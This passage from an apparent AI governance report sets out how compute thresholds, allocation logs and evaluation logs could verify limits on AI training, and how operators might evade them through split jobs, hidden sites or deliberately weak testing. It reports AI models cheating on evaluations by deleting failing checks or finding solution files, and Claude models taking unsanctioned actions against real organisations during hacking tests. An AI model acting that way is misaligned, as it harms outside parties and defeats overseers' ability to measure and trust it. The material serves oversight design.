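| Power readings and the strongest additional checks | 5.9% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The first figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a shorter number format, which runs faster. Only the last row falls below the threshold of 5 × 10^25, and to achieve that result inspectors must be able to rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed. The calculation also assumes that the declared work happened, which inspectors cannot confirm from a power meter.

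### Runs split into smaller jobs

An operator could instead split a large training run into small jobs that each look legitimate. Researchers call this *compute structuring*, after the way criminals break up large deposits to stay below the amount that a bank must report. A developer can train in stages, passing the partly trained model from one cloud account to the next, or train in parallel on several accounts that exchange updates.

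*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a two-step check for cloud companies. The first step compares each job with three limits: its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. The limit on total operations is set at about a hundredth of the legal threshold to catch training runs that have been split into smaller jobs.

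The second step adds the fragments together. It sums all of a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and also those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a combined total or rate is too high, inspectors look more closely. For this to work, cloud companies must verify their customers' identities and share reports with each other or with a central body. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part.

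They report no error rates because they did not run the method on any data. They reason instead that a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot reduce the computation that training requires. That is a good reason to expect few missed runs among the jobs the method examines, but the number of false alarms is unknown and could be very large. Under the example rule, the lower limit would be 5 × 10^23 operations. The method assumes that chips run at their theoretical maximum, so about 65 chips reserved for 90 days would exceed that limit. Almost any substantial inference service would therefore count as potentially training, and a company that trained several unrelated models one after another could look as if it had split up a single run.

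The method can also miss a run split into many small jobs, because it adds up only jobs that the first step has flagged. An operator could evade it by using more than 100 jobs that each stay below all three limits. Seferis and Fist accept that their approach fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, but they considered this unproven at large scale, citing experiments on models of up to a billion parameters. Since then, developers have trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, using methods that compress the updates between machines 146-fold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes another model, INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. According to the same paper, splitting a run into parallel parts is hard to detect unless cloud companies share information.

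### Sites that nobody has declared

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how large a run could escape all of these records by simulating an operator that spreads its chips over sites too small to register. Each site held at most the equivalent of 16 H100s and used an ordinary internet connection. In the simulation, $31 million of hardware at 34 sites could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within two years. A run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the example threshold, took 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion.

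Much of the computation in such a run would be wasted, because small sites have little memory and their copies of the model drift apart. Rahman estimates that the larger run would produce a model no better than one trained in a single data centre with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator of the example site could openly train an equally good model without breaking the rule. Hidden sites are therefore a greater danger under a complete pause or a much lower threshold than under the example rule.

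They would also leave traces, because somebody would have had to buy and install the chips, about 46,000 of them for the larger run. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protection and forensic accounting, and would require registration of any cluster that is fast or has a large amount of chip memory. Ansari is less confident that these measures will remain enough, and warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

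### Computation and capability

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. On that trend, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. The operator's declared run of 2 × 10^25 would then be enough to produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover, even though the run is legal and truthfully reported. The estimates date from 2023 and 2024, and the present rate may differ.

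Thresholds also assume that ability comes mainly from one long training run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* divides development into pre-training, post-training and deployment, and notes that the growth of computation for pre-training appears to have slowed. Developers now use much more computation in the other two stages, much of it for inference. In post-training, this includes generating the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning. After release, a model often gives better answers if it has more time to work on them, so an operator can improve its performance without further training.

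A record that divides chip-hours between training and inference therefore shows what the chips were doing, which may differ from the purpose of the work. If the operator generates a billion practice attempts at the example site and uses them to update the model elsewhere, every chip-hour at the example site is correctly labeled "inference", even though the work serves training.

### Should a pause allow only inference?

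This matters most for a proposal to let data centres keep running existing models during a pause but not train new ones. The most detailed version is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that existing systems would continue to serve users and support safety research while monitors checked that the data centres were not secretly training.

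The plan's supporters consider this affordable. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. They urge engineers to start building "inference-only retrofit kits" for existing sites.

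Under such a rule, companies would keep their customers and most of their revenue, which should make them less hostile to a pause. Inspectors would no longer have to estimate a training run's total compute or decide which operations count towards it, because any training at a monitored site would be a violation.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that simple measures could enforce limits on AI training. Examples include wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and recomputing a site's outputs accurately enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The post estimates that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. Governments could use that time to develop stronger measures.

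Recent work has made the second measure more plausible. According to MIRI's summary, a paper by Cankaya shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware, if they know how the operator arranged its hardware and software. Frequent wiping is further from being practical, since wiping even a single tray of chips would take an estimated 43 minutes.

The one-year guess also assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for a workaround. The main objection to relying on this approach is that permitted inference can itself advance AI. An operator could have its existing models write training data, design better algorithms and plan experiments, then use the results after the pause or at an undiscovered site. MIRI's summary of another paper, by Scher, concludes that lasting control of AI's abilities would require limits on research as well as computation.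 *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, on LessWrong, also predicts that checking only the split between training and inference would be too coarse to prevent covert development.

Inference-only operation looks like a sensible first measure for a pause of about a year, provided that inspectors also check what the inference is for. It would be a mistake to spend most of the verification budget on equipment that serves only this measure. Taps and exact reruns would still be useful if the parties later allowed some training under supervision, but a cap on traffic between servers would have to be removed.

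## The fields of a standard compute log

An oversight body needs a log that records what each job was for, in enough detail for someone else to check. Otherwise, an operator could truthfully report a million chip-hours of inference without revealing that it spent all of them preparing its next model. The most concrete design comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how their computation divides among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. It calls this verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, gives the working details.

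The proposal is to use VCAD for "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. Companies or governments would cap the share of computation that goes into making models more capable. In the newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". The cap limits a share of computation, unlike the example site's FLOP threshold, but the same log could support both rules.

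The process has four steps: the company logs every job, classifies the jobs, publishes the totals, and has an auditor check them.

### Logging every job

Each company would keep a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses, with one entry per job. Dean and Larsen distinguish four types of work. *R&D* covers training and experiments. *External inference* is running models for customers, and *internal inference* is running them for the company's own purposes. *Monitoring* is using models to check other jobs, for example to catch misuse. Every entry records the type of work and the chip-hours, and the other fields depend on the type.

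| Field | What the company records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | The owner, for R&D and monitoring; the account or access key, for inference | Who is responsible, and does one user stand behind many small jobs? |
| Chip type | The model of chip, for all work | How much computation could each chip-hour contain? |
| Time window | When the job ran, for all work | Do the jobs add up to the time available, and do they match the power and network records? |
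| Model | The model that ran, for all work except R&D | Did the company use a model that the rules restrict? |
| Data | Code and datasets, for R&D; the number of tokens, for other work | What did the job train on, or how much text did it process? |
| Transcript | The text that went in and came out, for inference and monitoring, unless a privacy contract forbids keeping it | What did the user ask the model to do? |
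| Feeds into training | Yes or no, for inference | Is this inference really a stage of training? |
| Links | Jobs that this job started, the AI agent that started it, or the jobs it monitors | Do several entries belong to one project? |

Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with a few invented entries. One records an R&D job of 96,000 hours on GB200 chips, with the owner's name, a program called train.py and a dataset called web-mix-v9. Another records a customer's job of 41 million tokens, and a third records a monitoring job of the same size. An auditor could follow the link in the monitoring entry to check whether the monitoring covered all of the customer's job.

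The links matter more now that AI agents launch experiments themselves. An employee might give an agent one instruction, and the agent might start 200 jobs overnight. The links let an auditor add up the jobs' compute and trace them back to the instruction, where the log would otherwise show 200 small entries with no connection between them. The same field would help with the split training runs that Seferis and Fist try to detect, if the operator fills it in honestly.

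The model field would help auditors enforce rules that don't depend on the amount of computation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier. An auditor enforcing this rule would have to see which model each internal job used and whether the job helped with AI research. Lifland adds that the auditor would have to account for all other computation, since a company could run a forbidden model on chips the log doesn't cover.

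Transcripts have a large gap because some customers buy *zero data retention*, a contract under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these jobs, the log contains only the account, the model, the times and the token count. A company that wanted to hide research inside customer traffic would have good reason to put it under such a contract.

### From jobs to a published allocation

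The company next converts its different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs, and estimates how much chip time was idle. Idle time includes spare chips kept ready for failures, equipment downtime, and new racks not yet in service.

Dean and Larsen sort jobs by whether they contribute to *capabilities*, meaning what models can do. They count any computation that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. AI classifiers and human reviewers would share the sorting.

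The resulting disclosure is a short list of percentages. Dean and Larsen give two hypothetical examples, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for the same company after it has moved computation away from capabilities.

| Use of computation | Full speed | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
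| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. A company that trains on its customers' conversations therefore has to count the computation used to produce those conversations as capability work, even though customers paid for it.

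Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the percentages, explain how the company and its auditor reached them, list the conversion ratios between chips and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its computation.

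The detection formula for network records also applies to this sample. If 10% of the computation in the non-capabilities category belonged to capability projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but six disclosures over 12 weeks would raise the chance to about 97%. These figures assume that an honest random process picks the projects and that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is doubtful if the company writes the description.

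*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The publication is voluntary, and readers cannot compare categories across companies until the companies agree on definitions.

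### What the auditor has to establish

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company's declared computation follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no undeclared computation. Publication is useful but less essential. Lifland notes that a regulator could enforce most rules with confidential, verified figures, which may make the idea easier for states to accept.

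Dean and Larsen do not think their basic process is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to defeat the process. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the cap. This estimate is for a process that dates from November 2026, and trials could show it to be too low. It also depends on auditors getting unusually wide access. The AI Futures Project describes auditors who would act like privileged employees and could check for themselves that computation labelled as external inference really served outside customers.

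An error of 6% would matter a lot under a 15% cap. If the 6% refers to a company's total computation, a company that reported exactly 15% might be using 21% for capabilities, 40% more than the rule allows. The proposal could still enforce a large shift, such as the one from 66% to 20% in the sample disclosures. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a company had exceeded its cap by two or three percentage points.

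### A ledger for the example site

The oversight body can first calculate the chip-hours available at the example site by multiplying the number of attested chips by the hours in the 90-day period. The total is 54.0 million chip-hours, and the operator's log should account for all of them. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

| Use in the log | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Computation it could contain (FLOP) |
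|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 43.20 | 80% | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Serving users | 5.40 | 10% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Internal inference | 2.70 | 5% | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Idle chips | 1.62 | 3% | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 1.08 | 2% | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **54.00** | **100%** | **7.8 × 10^25** |

The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 500 chips working for the whole period, or the entire site working for 43 hours. It could contain about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the notification threshold. Even if the hidden work used 8-bit numbers and ran at the chips' theoretical top speed, it would reach 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. Idle time is 7% in the sample disclosures, more than twice what this operator reports, so the operator may simply have failed to log some of its idle chips.

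Under a FLOP threshold, the gap matters mainly in combination with other runs. An operator that declared a run of 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the limit by continuing it in the unexplained hours. The gap could also hold more than 1,500 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. These would never trigger a rule about large runs, but the operator might learn from them how to make its next large run more efficient.

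The biggest uncertainty is in the entry that the operator logged in full. The large run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP if its utilisation was 13%, and 6.2 × 10^25 if it was 40%. That difference is about 27 times the computation that could fit in the gap. If the operator had used every other entry in the ledger to conceal one other run at 40% utilisation, that run would have used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. An auditor with limited time should therefore examine the large run's code, data and counter readings before looking for the missing 2%.

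Other measurements can test some of the smaller entries. Serving users took the equivalent of 2,500 chips working full time. At the rates Cankaya assumed, with each token taking about 250 bytes once packaged for sending, those chips should produce roughly 7.5 gigabits of outgoing network traffic per second. The idle entry is equivalent to 750 chips doing nothing for 90 days, and a power meter could show whether they drew more current than idle chips should. Internal inference is the hardest to test from outside because its results can stay on the site, so the auditor depends heavily on transcripts and links for that entry.

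The ledger also shows why the reporting interval matters. At 40% utilisation, the large run would cross the threshold after about 72 days. Five fortnightly disclosures would be due by then, and the first would already show 20,000 chips assigned to one job. A quarterly report would arrive about 18 days after the crossing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a similar complaint about US congressional bills that rely on regular reports, asking what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

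### Three jobs that are hard to classify

Classification matters little under the example site's present rule, which applies to the size of a run whatever its purpose. If the parties replaced that rule with a 15% cap on capability work, the operator could use 8.1 million chip-hours for such work in 90 days. Suppose also that its 2.7 million chip-hours of internal inference consisted of three jobs of 0.9 million each, all of which the operator classified as safety or product work. If the auditor reclassified all three as capability work, they would use a third of the allowance.

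In the first job, a safety team has a new model attempt thousands of hacking tasks to find out how dangerous it is. Dean and Larsen include evaluations in internal inference and would exempt those without significant effects on capabilities. But the test also produces a collection of successful hacking attempts, which a developer could use to train a model to hack better. The auditor can check the field that records whether the outputs feed into training, and then search the data fields of later R&D jobs for the same files. If the files never reappear, the job should count as safety work. The auditor can't know this on the day of the test, so the company may have to correct an earlier disclosure if somebody later trains on the results.

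In the second job, coding agents look for ways to serve the current model to customers with less compute. The operator describes this as product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would exempt narrow product development, but more efficient inference is broader than that because it also lets the operator generate more practice attempts for reinforcement learning with the same chips. Dean and Larsen's definition covers experiments to improve algorithms, so this job should count. The AI Futures Project treats efficiency gains of this kind as a weakness even of a complete pause on training, because staff could keep finding them while the chips only served customers.

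In the third job, a model writes example conversations that the operator will use to teach its next model to refuse dangerous requests. The purpose is safety, but Dean and Larsen list generating data as a central capability activity, and Erben and colleagues warned that safety training often improves a model in other ways. The auditor could ask for a comparison between a small model trained on the conversations and one trained without them. If the model trained on them did no better on ordinary tasks, the operator would have a reasonable case for an exemption. Without such evidence, the job should count as capability work.

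That default follows a principle of Westover and Sheffield, who think it is much better to count harmless work as capability research than to exempt work that speeds up AI. They also advise against spending effort on classifying jobs that use little computation. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because exempting safety research leaves companies room to do it, and because serving outside customers spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do. If auditors find the safety and product exemptions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both.

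The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in August 2026 that pacing apply only to automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, above thresholds that analysts would set in advance. That would exempt much of what Dean and Larsen count. An operator should therefore keep the underlying fields as well as its final labels, so that an auditor can re-sort the same jobs under another definition.

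### Incentives to mislabel

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, grants that limits on computation are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen share much of this worry. Two of the evasions that concern them most are misclassified capability work and the use of outside computation, and they note that neither requires an explicit lie. A research manager who wants more chips has a reason to describe a project as safety work, and the reviewer may work for the same company.

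Dean and Larsen want to make false reporting riskier. In its disclosure, the company would state explicitly that it is not engaging in either practice. It would first publish this disclosure under SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and later in financial disclosures or some other channel with real liability. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies more carefully once they are answerable for the figures. They acknowledge that executives may still lie, or that staff may conspire without the executives' knowledge.

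Liability is weaker when people can reasonably disagree about the classification. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety from capability research, because companies know far more about the work and most projects contain some of both. It suggests that regulators instead count computation as safety research only if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions for material such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this computation for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

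Researchers may avoid safety experiments on a company's best models if they have to publish how those models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin by reserving about 5% of computation for published safety research, an amount small enough to tolerate even if companies misused all of it. The share could rise to 25% if the system worked. This is better than asking auditors to judge intentions, but it would be harder to use between rival states, which may not want to share even their safety research with each other.

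Outside computation is harder to monitor because it never appears in the company's log. An operator could pay another firm to generate training data, or let a customer run experiments on its public models and then collect the results. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from their customers. The auditor could look for purchases in the accounts and for unfamiliar datasets in the R&D entries, but neither check would find an algorithm that another firm had discovered and described to the company by phone. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the allocation if governments imposed harsh penalties. This again depends on a legal system that both sides trust.

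### What an international log would need

Dean and Larsen designed their log for companies under one government, with auditors who can visit and ask questions. An oversight body working across borders would need extra fields to connect each entry to physical evidence. The table shows what these fields might contain for the large run at the example site.

| Added field | Entry for the large run | What it allows the oversight body to check |
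|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | The site's registered name and the identifiers of the 20,000 chips, with the dates each one served | No chip appears in two jobs or at two sites at once |
| Attestation references | Hashes of the chips' signed reports during the job | The chips were genuine and ran approved firmware |
| Starting and final parameters | Hashes of the model that the job loaded and of each version it saved | The run did not continue earlier training at another site |
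| Computation | Number format, counter reading and estimated FLOP | Chip-hours convert correctly into the units of the rule |
| Clock | Start and end in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), with the maximum clock error | The entry matches the records from network taps and power meters |
| Rule version | The classification and the edition of the rules behind it | Two operators sorted similar jobs in the same way |
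| Retention date | The earliest date on which the operator may delete the entry and its contents | The evidence still exists when somebody asks for it |

The starting parameters supply information missing from the domestic design, which requires a model in every type of entry except R&D. The list of chips has to include dates because the operator would probably replace some of the 20,000 chips over 90 days as hardware failed, and a list from the first day would soon be wrong.

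Common units need a fixed table of conversion ratios. Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its own ratios, which is adequate if a domestic regulator can challenge them. The choice of ratio can greatly change what an operator reports. If an operator uses 10,000 H100s for capabilities work and 4,000 GB200 GPUs to serve customers, and each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, half of its computation goes to capabilities. Mixing number formats gives a ratio of 10, which lowers that share to 20% even though the operator uses its chips in the same way. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards that work the same way across companies and jurisdictions, and a treaty would have to extend them to chips that only one side makes.

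Time zones alone could produce a large false gap in the accounts. California is 16 hours behind Beijing in winter. If a site in each place had 25,000 chips and closed its fortnightly accounts at local midnight, the two periods would end 16 hours apart. A job that moved between the sites at that point could cause 400,000 chip-hours to be counted twice or not at all, which is more than a third of the example site's unexplained time. Using UTC avoids the problem, and the tap and power records can expose a site whose clock is wrong.

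How long operators must keep the records depends on how long the models last. Since a developer can resume training from a saved copy, an entry from 2026 might be needed to add up the computation in a model released in 2028. A sensible minimum would be to keep each R&D entry for as long as the operator uses any model descended from that job. The customer transcripts are more sensitive and could have a shorter limit. Storage is a minor obstacle for a data centre. Text without its network packaging takes about four bytes per token, so at the output rates Cankaya assumed, the text that the example site sent to users in 90 days would fill about 117 terabytes.

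A fixed list of fields also protects the operator, who can check that the message leaving Cankaya's secure evaluation environment contains only the fields agreed in advance. Free-text fields would weaken that protection, because a long written explanation could easily hide a message. The international form should therefore use numbers, hashes and fixed categories, and leave project descriptions like those in VCAD for auditors to read inside the facility.

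## What an evaluation log must record

If the large run at the example site really took 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it crossed the threshold, and the operator must submit the finished model for evaluation. Compute records don't show what the model can do. To find out, the oversight body needs an *evaluation log*, the full record of a model test: the model, settings, tasks, outputs and scores.

Suppose the operator reports only that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A different test could have given the same model a very different score, even if the only change was to allow more attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so a tester could honestly report either 10% or 65%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading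 models. The researchers often got different outcomes when they gave the same agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) the same task under identical conditions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could also make an agent fail.

Developers usually want high scores, because these attract customers. Under a treaty, a high score for hacking could bring restrictions, so the operator may prefer a low one. The operator can get a low score by testing the model badly, without forging anything.

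### Existing guidance

The nearest thing to an international standard is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of these practices in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March.

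Canada's contribution is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the federal industry department. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provides a working file format through Inspect, its software for running evaluations. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the format's fields.

| Part of the record | Network | ISED | Inspect's log format |
|---|---|---|---|
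| Model and settings | Record the version, provider and all settings | Share the version and any setting that could affect the result | Fields for both, and for changes during a run |
| Safeguards | Record whether they were on, and any attempt to bypass them | Not listed separately | No dedicated field |
| Transcripts | Keep those of the model and of the grader | Not in the minimum list | Can store every message and event |
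| Grader | Check it against human grades | Give its prompt and version, and say how far people checked it | Names the grader, with no dedicated field for its error rate |
| Discarded work | Keep the settings tried, and label the purpose of each run | Not listed | Marks each run as started, successful, cancelled or failed |
| Uncertainty | Report it | Give confidence intervals in almost all cases | Stores the statistics that the test calculates |
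| Conflicts of interest | Not covered | Disclose them | No dedicated field |

The differences mostly follow from purpose. The Network advises testers on what to keep in their own files, while ISED advises them on what to tell other people. Inspect records what its software can detect, but it can't detect whether the company serving the model had switched its safeguards on, so somebody has to enter that by hand.

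NIST's draft covers similar topics to the Network's document, but its recommendations on disclosure are more cautious. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends only that testers "consider" giving results for individual tasks, and it describes releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice". The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety.

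An oversight body would need to combine these lists into one fixed form. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members and their guests did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and ISED warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming. One compromise would be to fix the fields but let testers choose their methods.

The Network's guidance also excludes the tests that a treaty would need most, those of agents, safeguards and *propensity* (how a model tends to behave). It covers automated tests of ability, though according to the guidance many of its practices apply to agents too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

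### The model and the test conditions

**Model version.** A model's name does not identify the exact parameters tested, so an international log should include the hash of the final parameters from the compute log. Proving that the tested model matches that hash takes further work. The Network warns that companies serving the same model may give it materially different abilities, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits or limiting how much text it can read at once. A faulty setup can also weaken a model unnoticed. If the log omits these details, a reader may mistake the failures of a weakened copy for the limits of the original. Inspect records *fallbacks*, where another model answered in place of the one under test.

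An evaluation log must record which safeguards were on during the test. Safeguards are filters and other protections that developers add to stop users from getting dangerous help. In 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A reader who didn't know the safeguards were off might expect the same behaviour from a product that Anthropic releases with them on. Mistaking refusal for inability is more dangerous for a treaty, because a model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, but somebody who steals its parameters can remove the refusals.

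**Task set and version.** Scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if the tasks are equally hard. Inspect records the task version, the identity of each task and the exact version of the testing code. It also records whether the tester had changed the code without saving those changes to the official version. If so, anyone who downloads the official code will run a different test.

The log should also state whether the tasks were public, because a model may have seen their answers in training. ISED suggests keeping a large share of the tasks private and comparing results on the private and public tasks. Without that comparison, a reader could mistake recalled answers for an ability to solve the tasks.

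**System prompt and tools.** The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before its task. Tools might include a web browser or a command line. A model may fail a hacking task because it has no command line, and the score does not distinguish this from a lack of skill. The Network says that testers comparing models should always grade them the same way but need not give them the same prompt, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

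**Sampling settings.** A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the log should record the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice is. An inspector without these settings could repeat the test, get a different answer and wrongly suspect fraud. The output can vary even at temperature zero, including when inspectors rerun recorded traffic. The log should also include reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, because more effort generally raises the score.

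### How hard the tester tried

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They rewrite confusing instructions, adjust settings and add tools, then see whether the score rises. If the log omits these efforts, a reader can't tell an incapable model from one that nobody tried hard to test.

The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final result. If a tester tunes and reports on the same tasks, the prompt may suit those tasks better than others, and the score would then overstate the model's ability. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

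Under a treaty, the oversight body has more reason to worry about a score that is too low than one that is too high, so the Network's advice to record every setting tried and discarded is especially useful. If the operator tried 12 prompts and chose one that scored 30% in tuning over one that scored 45%, the inspectors should ask why. If the operator tried only one prompt, they should treat the result as a minimum.

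The log must also record the number of attempts per task, the budget for each attempt and the rule for combining their results. Inspect can limit an attempt by tokens, messages, time or cost, and it records which limit ended the attempt. This matters because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a break-in may have been about to succeed. The rule for combining results should depend on the threat. If an attacker can retry without being noticed, one success is enough, so the share of tasks that the model solved at least once is the better measure. The average success rate over all attempts is closer to the odds for an attacker who would be caught after one failure.

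### Transcripts and graders

A transcript contains everything the model received, wrote and did during an attempt, and is the only part of the log that can show how the model got its score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Network lists typical methods: searching for the answers online, deleting the checks that a program fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. Without transcripts, a reader would mistake these for successes at the intended task.

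Transcripts can also show that the settings in the log were wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a settings field would have recorded "no internet", but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

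Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The fourth incident happened in January and staff found it in August, so an operator that kept only its scores, or deleted transcripts after six months, could not have found it.

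People can't read that many transcripts, so software has to do most of the reading. UK AISI's *Analysis* describes Inspect's tools for finding misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The Network advises checking these tools against human judgement on a representative sample. The same advice applies to graders, since language models now mark many tests that have no single correct answer.

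A reader who doesn't know a grader's error rate may mistake its errors for the model's. If testers have measured how often the grader fails a real success and passes a real failure, they can correct the score:

true success rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly passed) ÷ (1 − share of successes wrongly failed − share of failures wrongly passed)

If the reported success rate is 30% and the grader wrongly fails 20% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures, the true rate is about 33%. If the grader instead fails half of all successes and never passes a failure, the true rate is 60%. The log should therefore include the grader's version and instructions, its own transcripts, and the results of the human check.

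Simple answer keys can be wrong too. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When they removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures, because confident, correct answers on those tasks had been marked wrong.

### Missing runs and statistical uncertainty

An operator can also choose which run to submit. Suppose its model scores below the treaty limit in half of all runs. If the operator runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, it has a 97% chance of reporting one below the limit (1 − 0.5^5). Each log would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the submitted one would wrongly take its score as typical.

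An evaluation log should list every run, including cancelled and crashed ones, with the reason each one ended. Inspect's log format helps by recording how many tasks the tester planned and how many were completed. If somebody later uses Inspect's functions to edit a score or mark an attempt as invalid, the log can record who did it, when and why. But Inspect can't stop an operator from deleting a whole log file.

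Even in an honest single run, the score depends partly on luck, because the tasks are only a sample of those the tester could have used. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of about 79 to 92%, so a reader who saw only the two scores could easily infer a difference that doesn't exist.

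Repeating the same tasks narrows the confidence interval less than adding new ones. If a model succeeds on 150 of 500 attempts and each attempt is at a new task, the interval is about 26 to 34%. If the 500 attempts are five tries at each of 100 tasks, and the model always solves or always fails a given task, the interval is 21 to 39%. In AI 800-3, NIST analyzed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical method suited to such grouped data, and found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

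### One score, two readings

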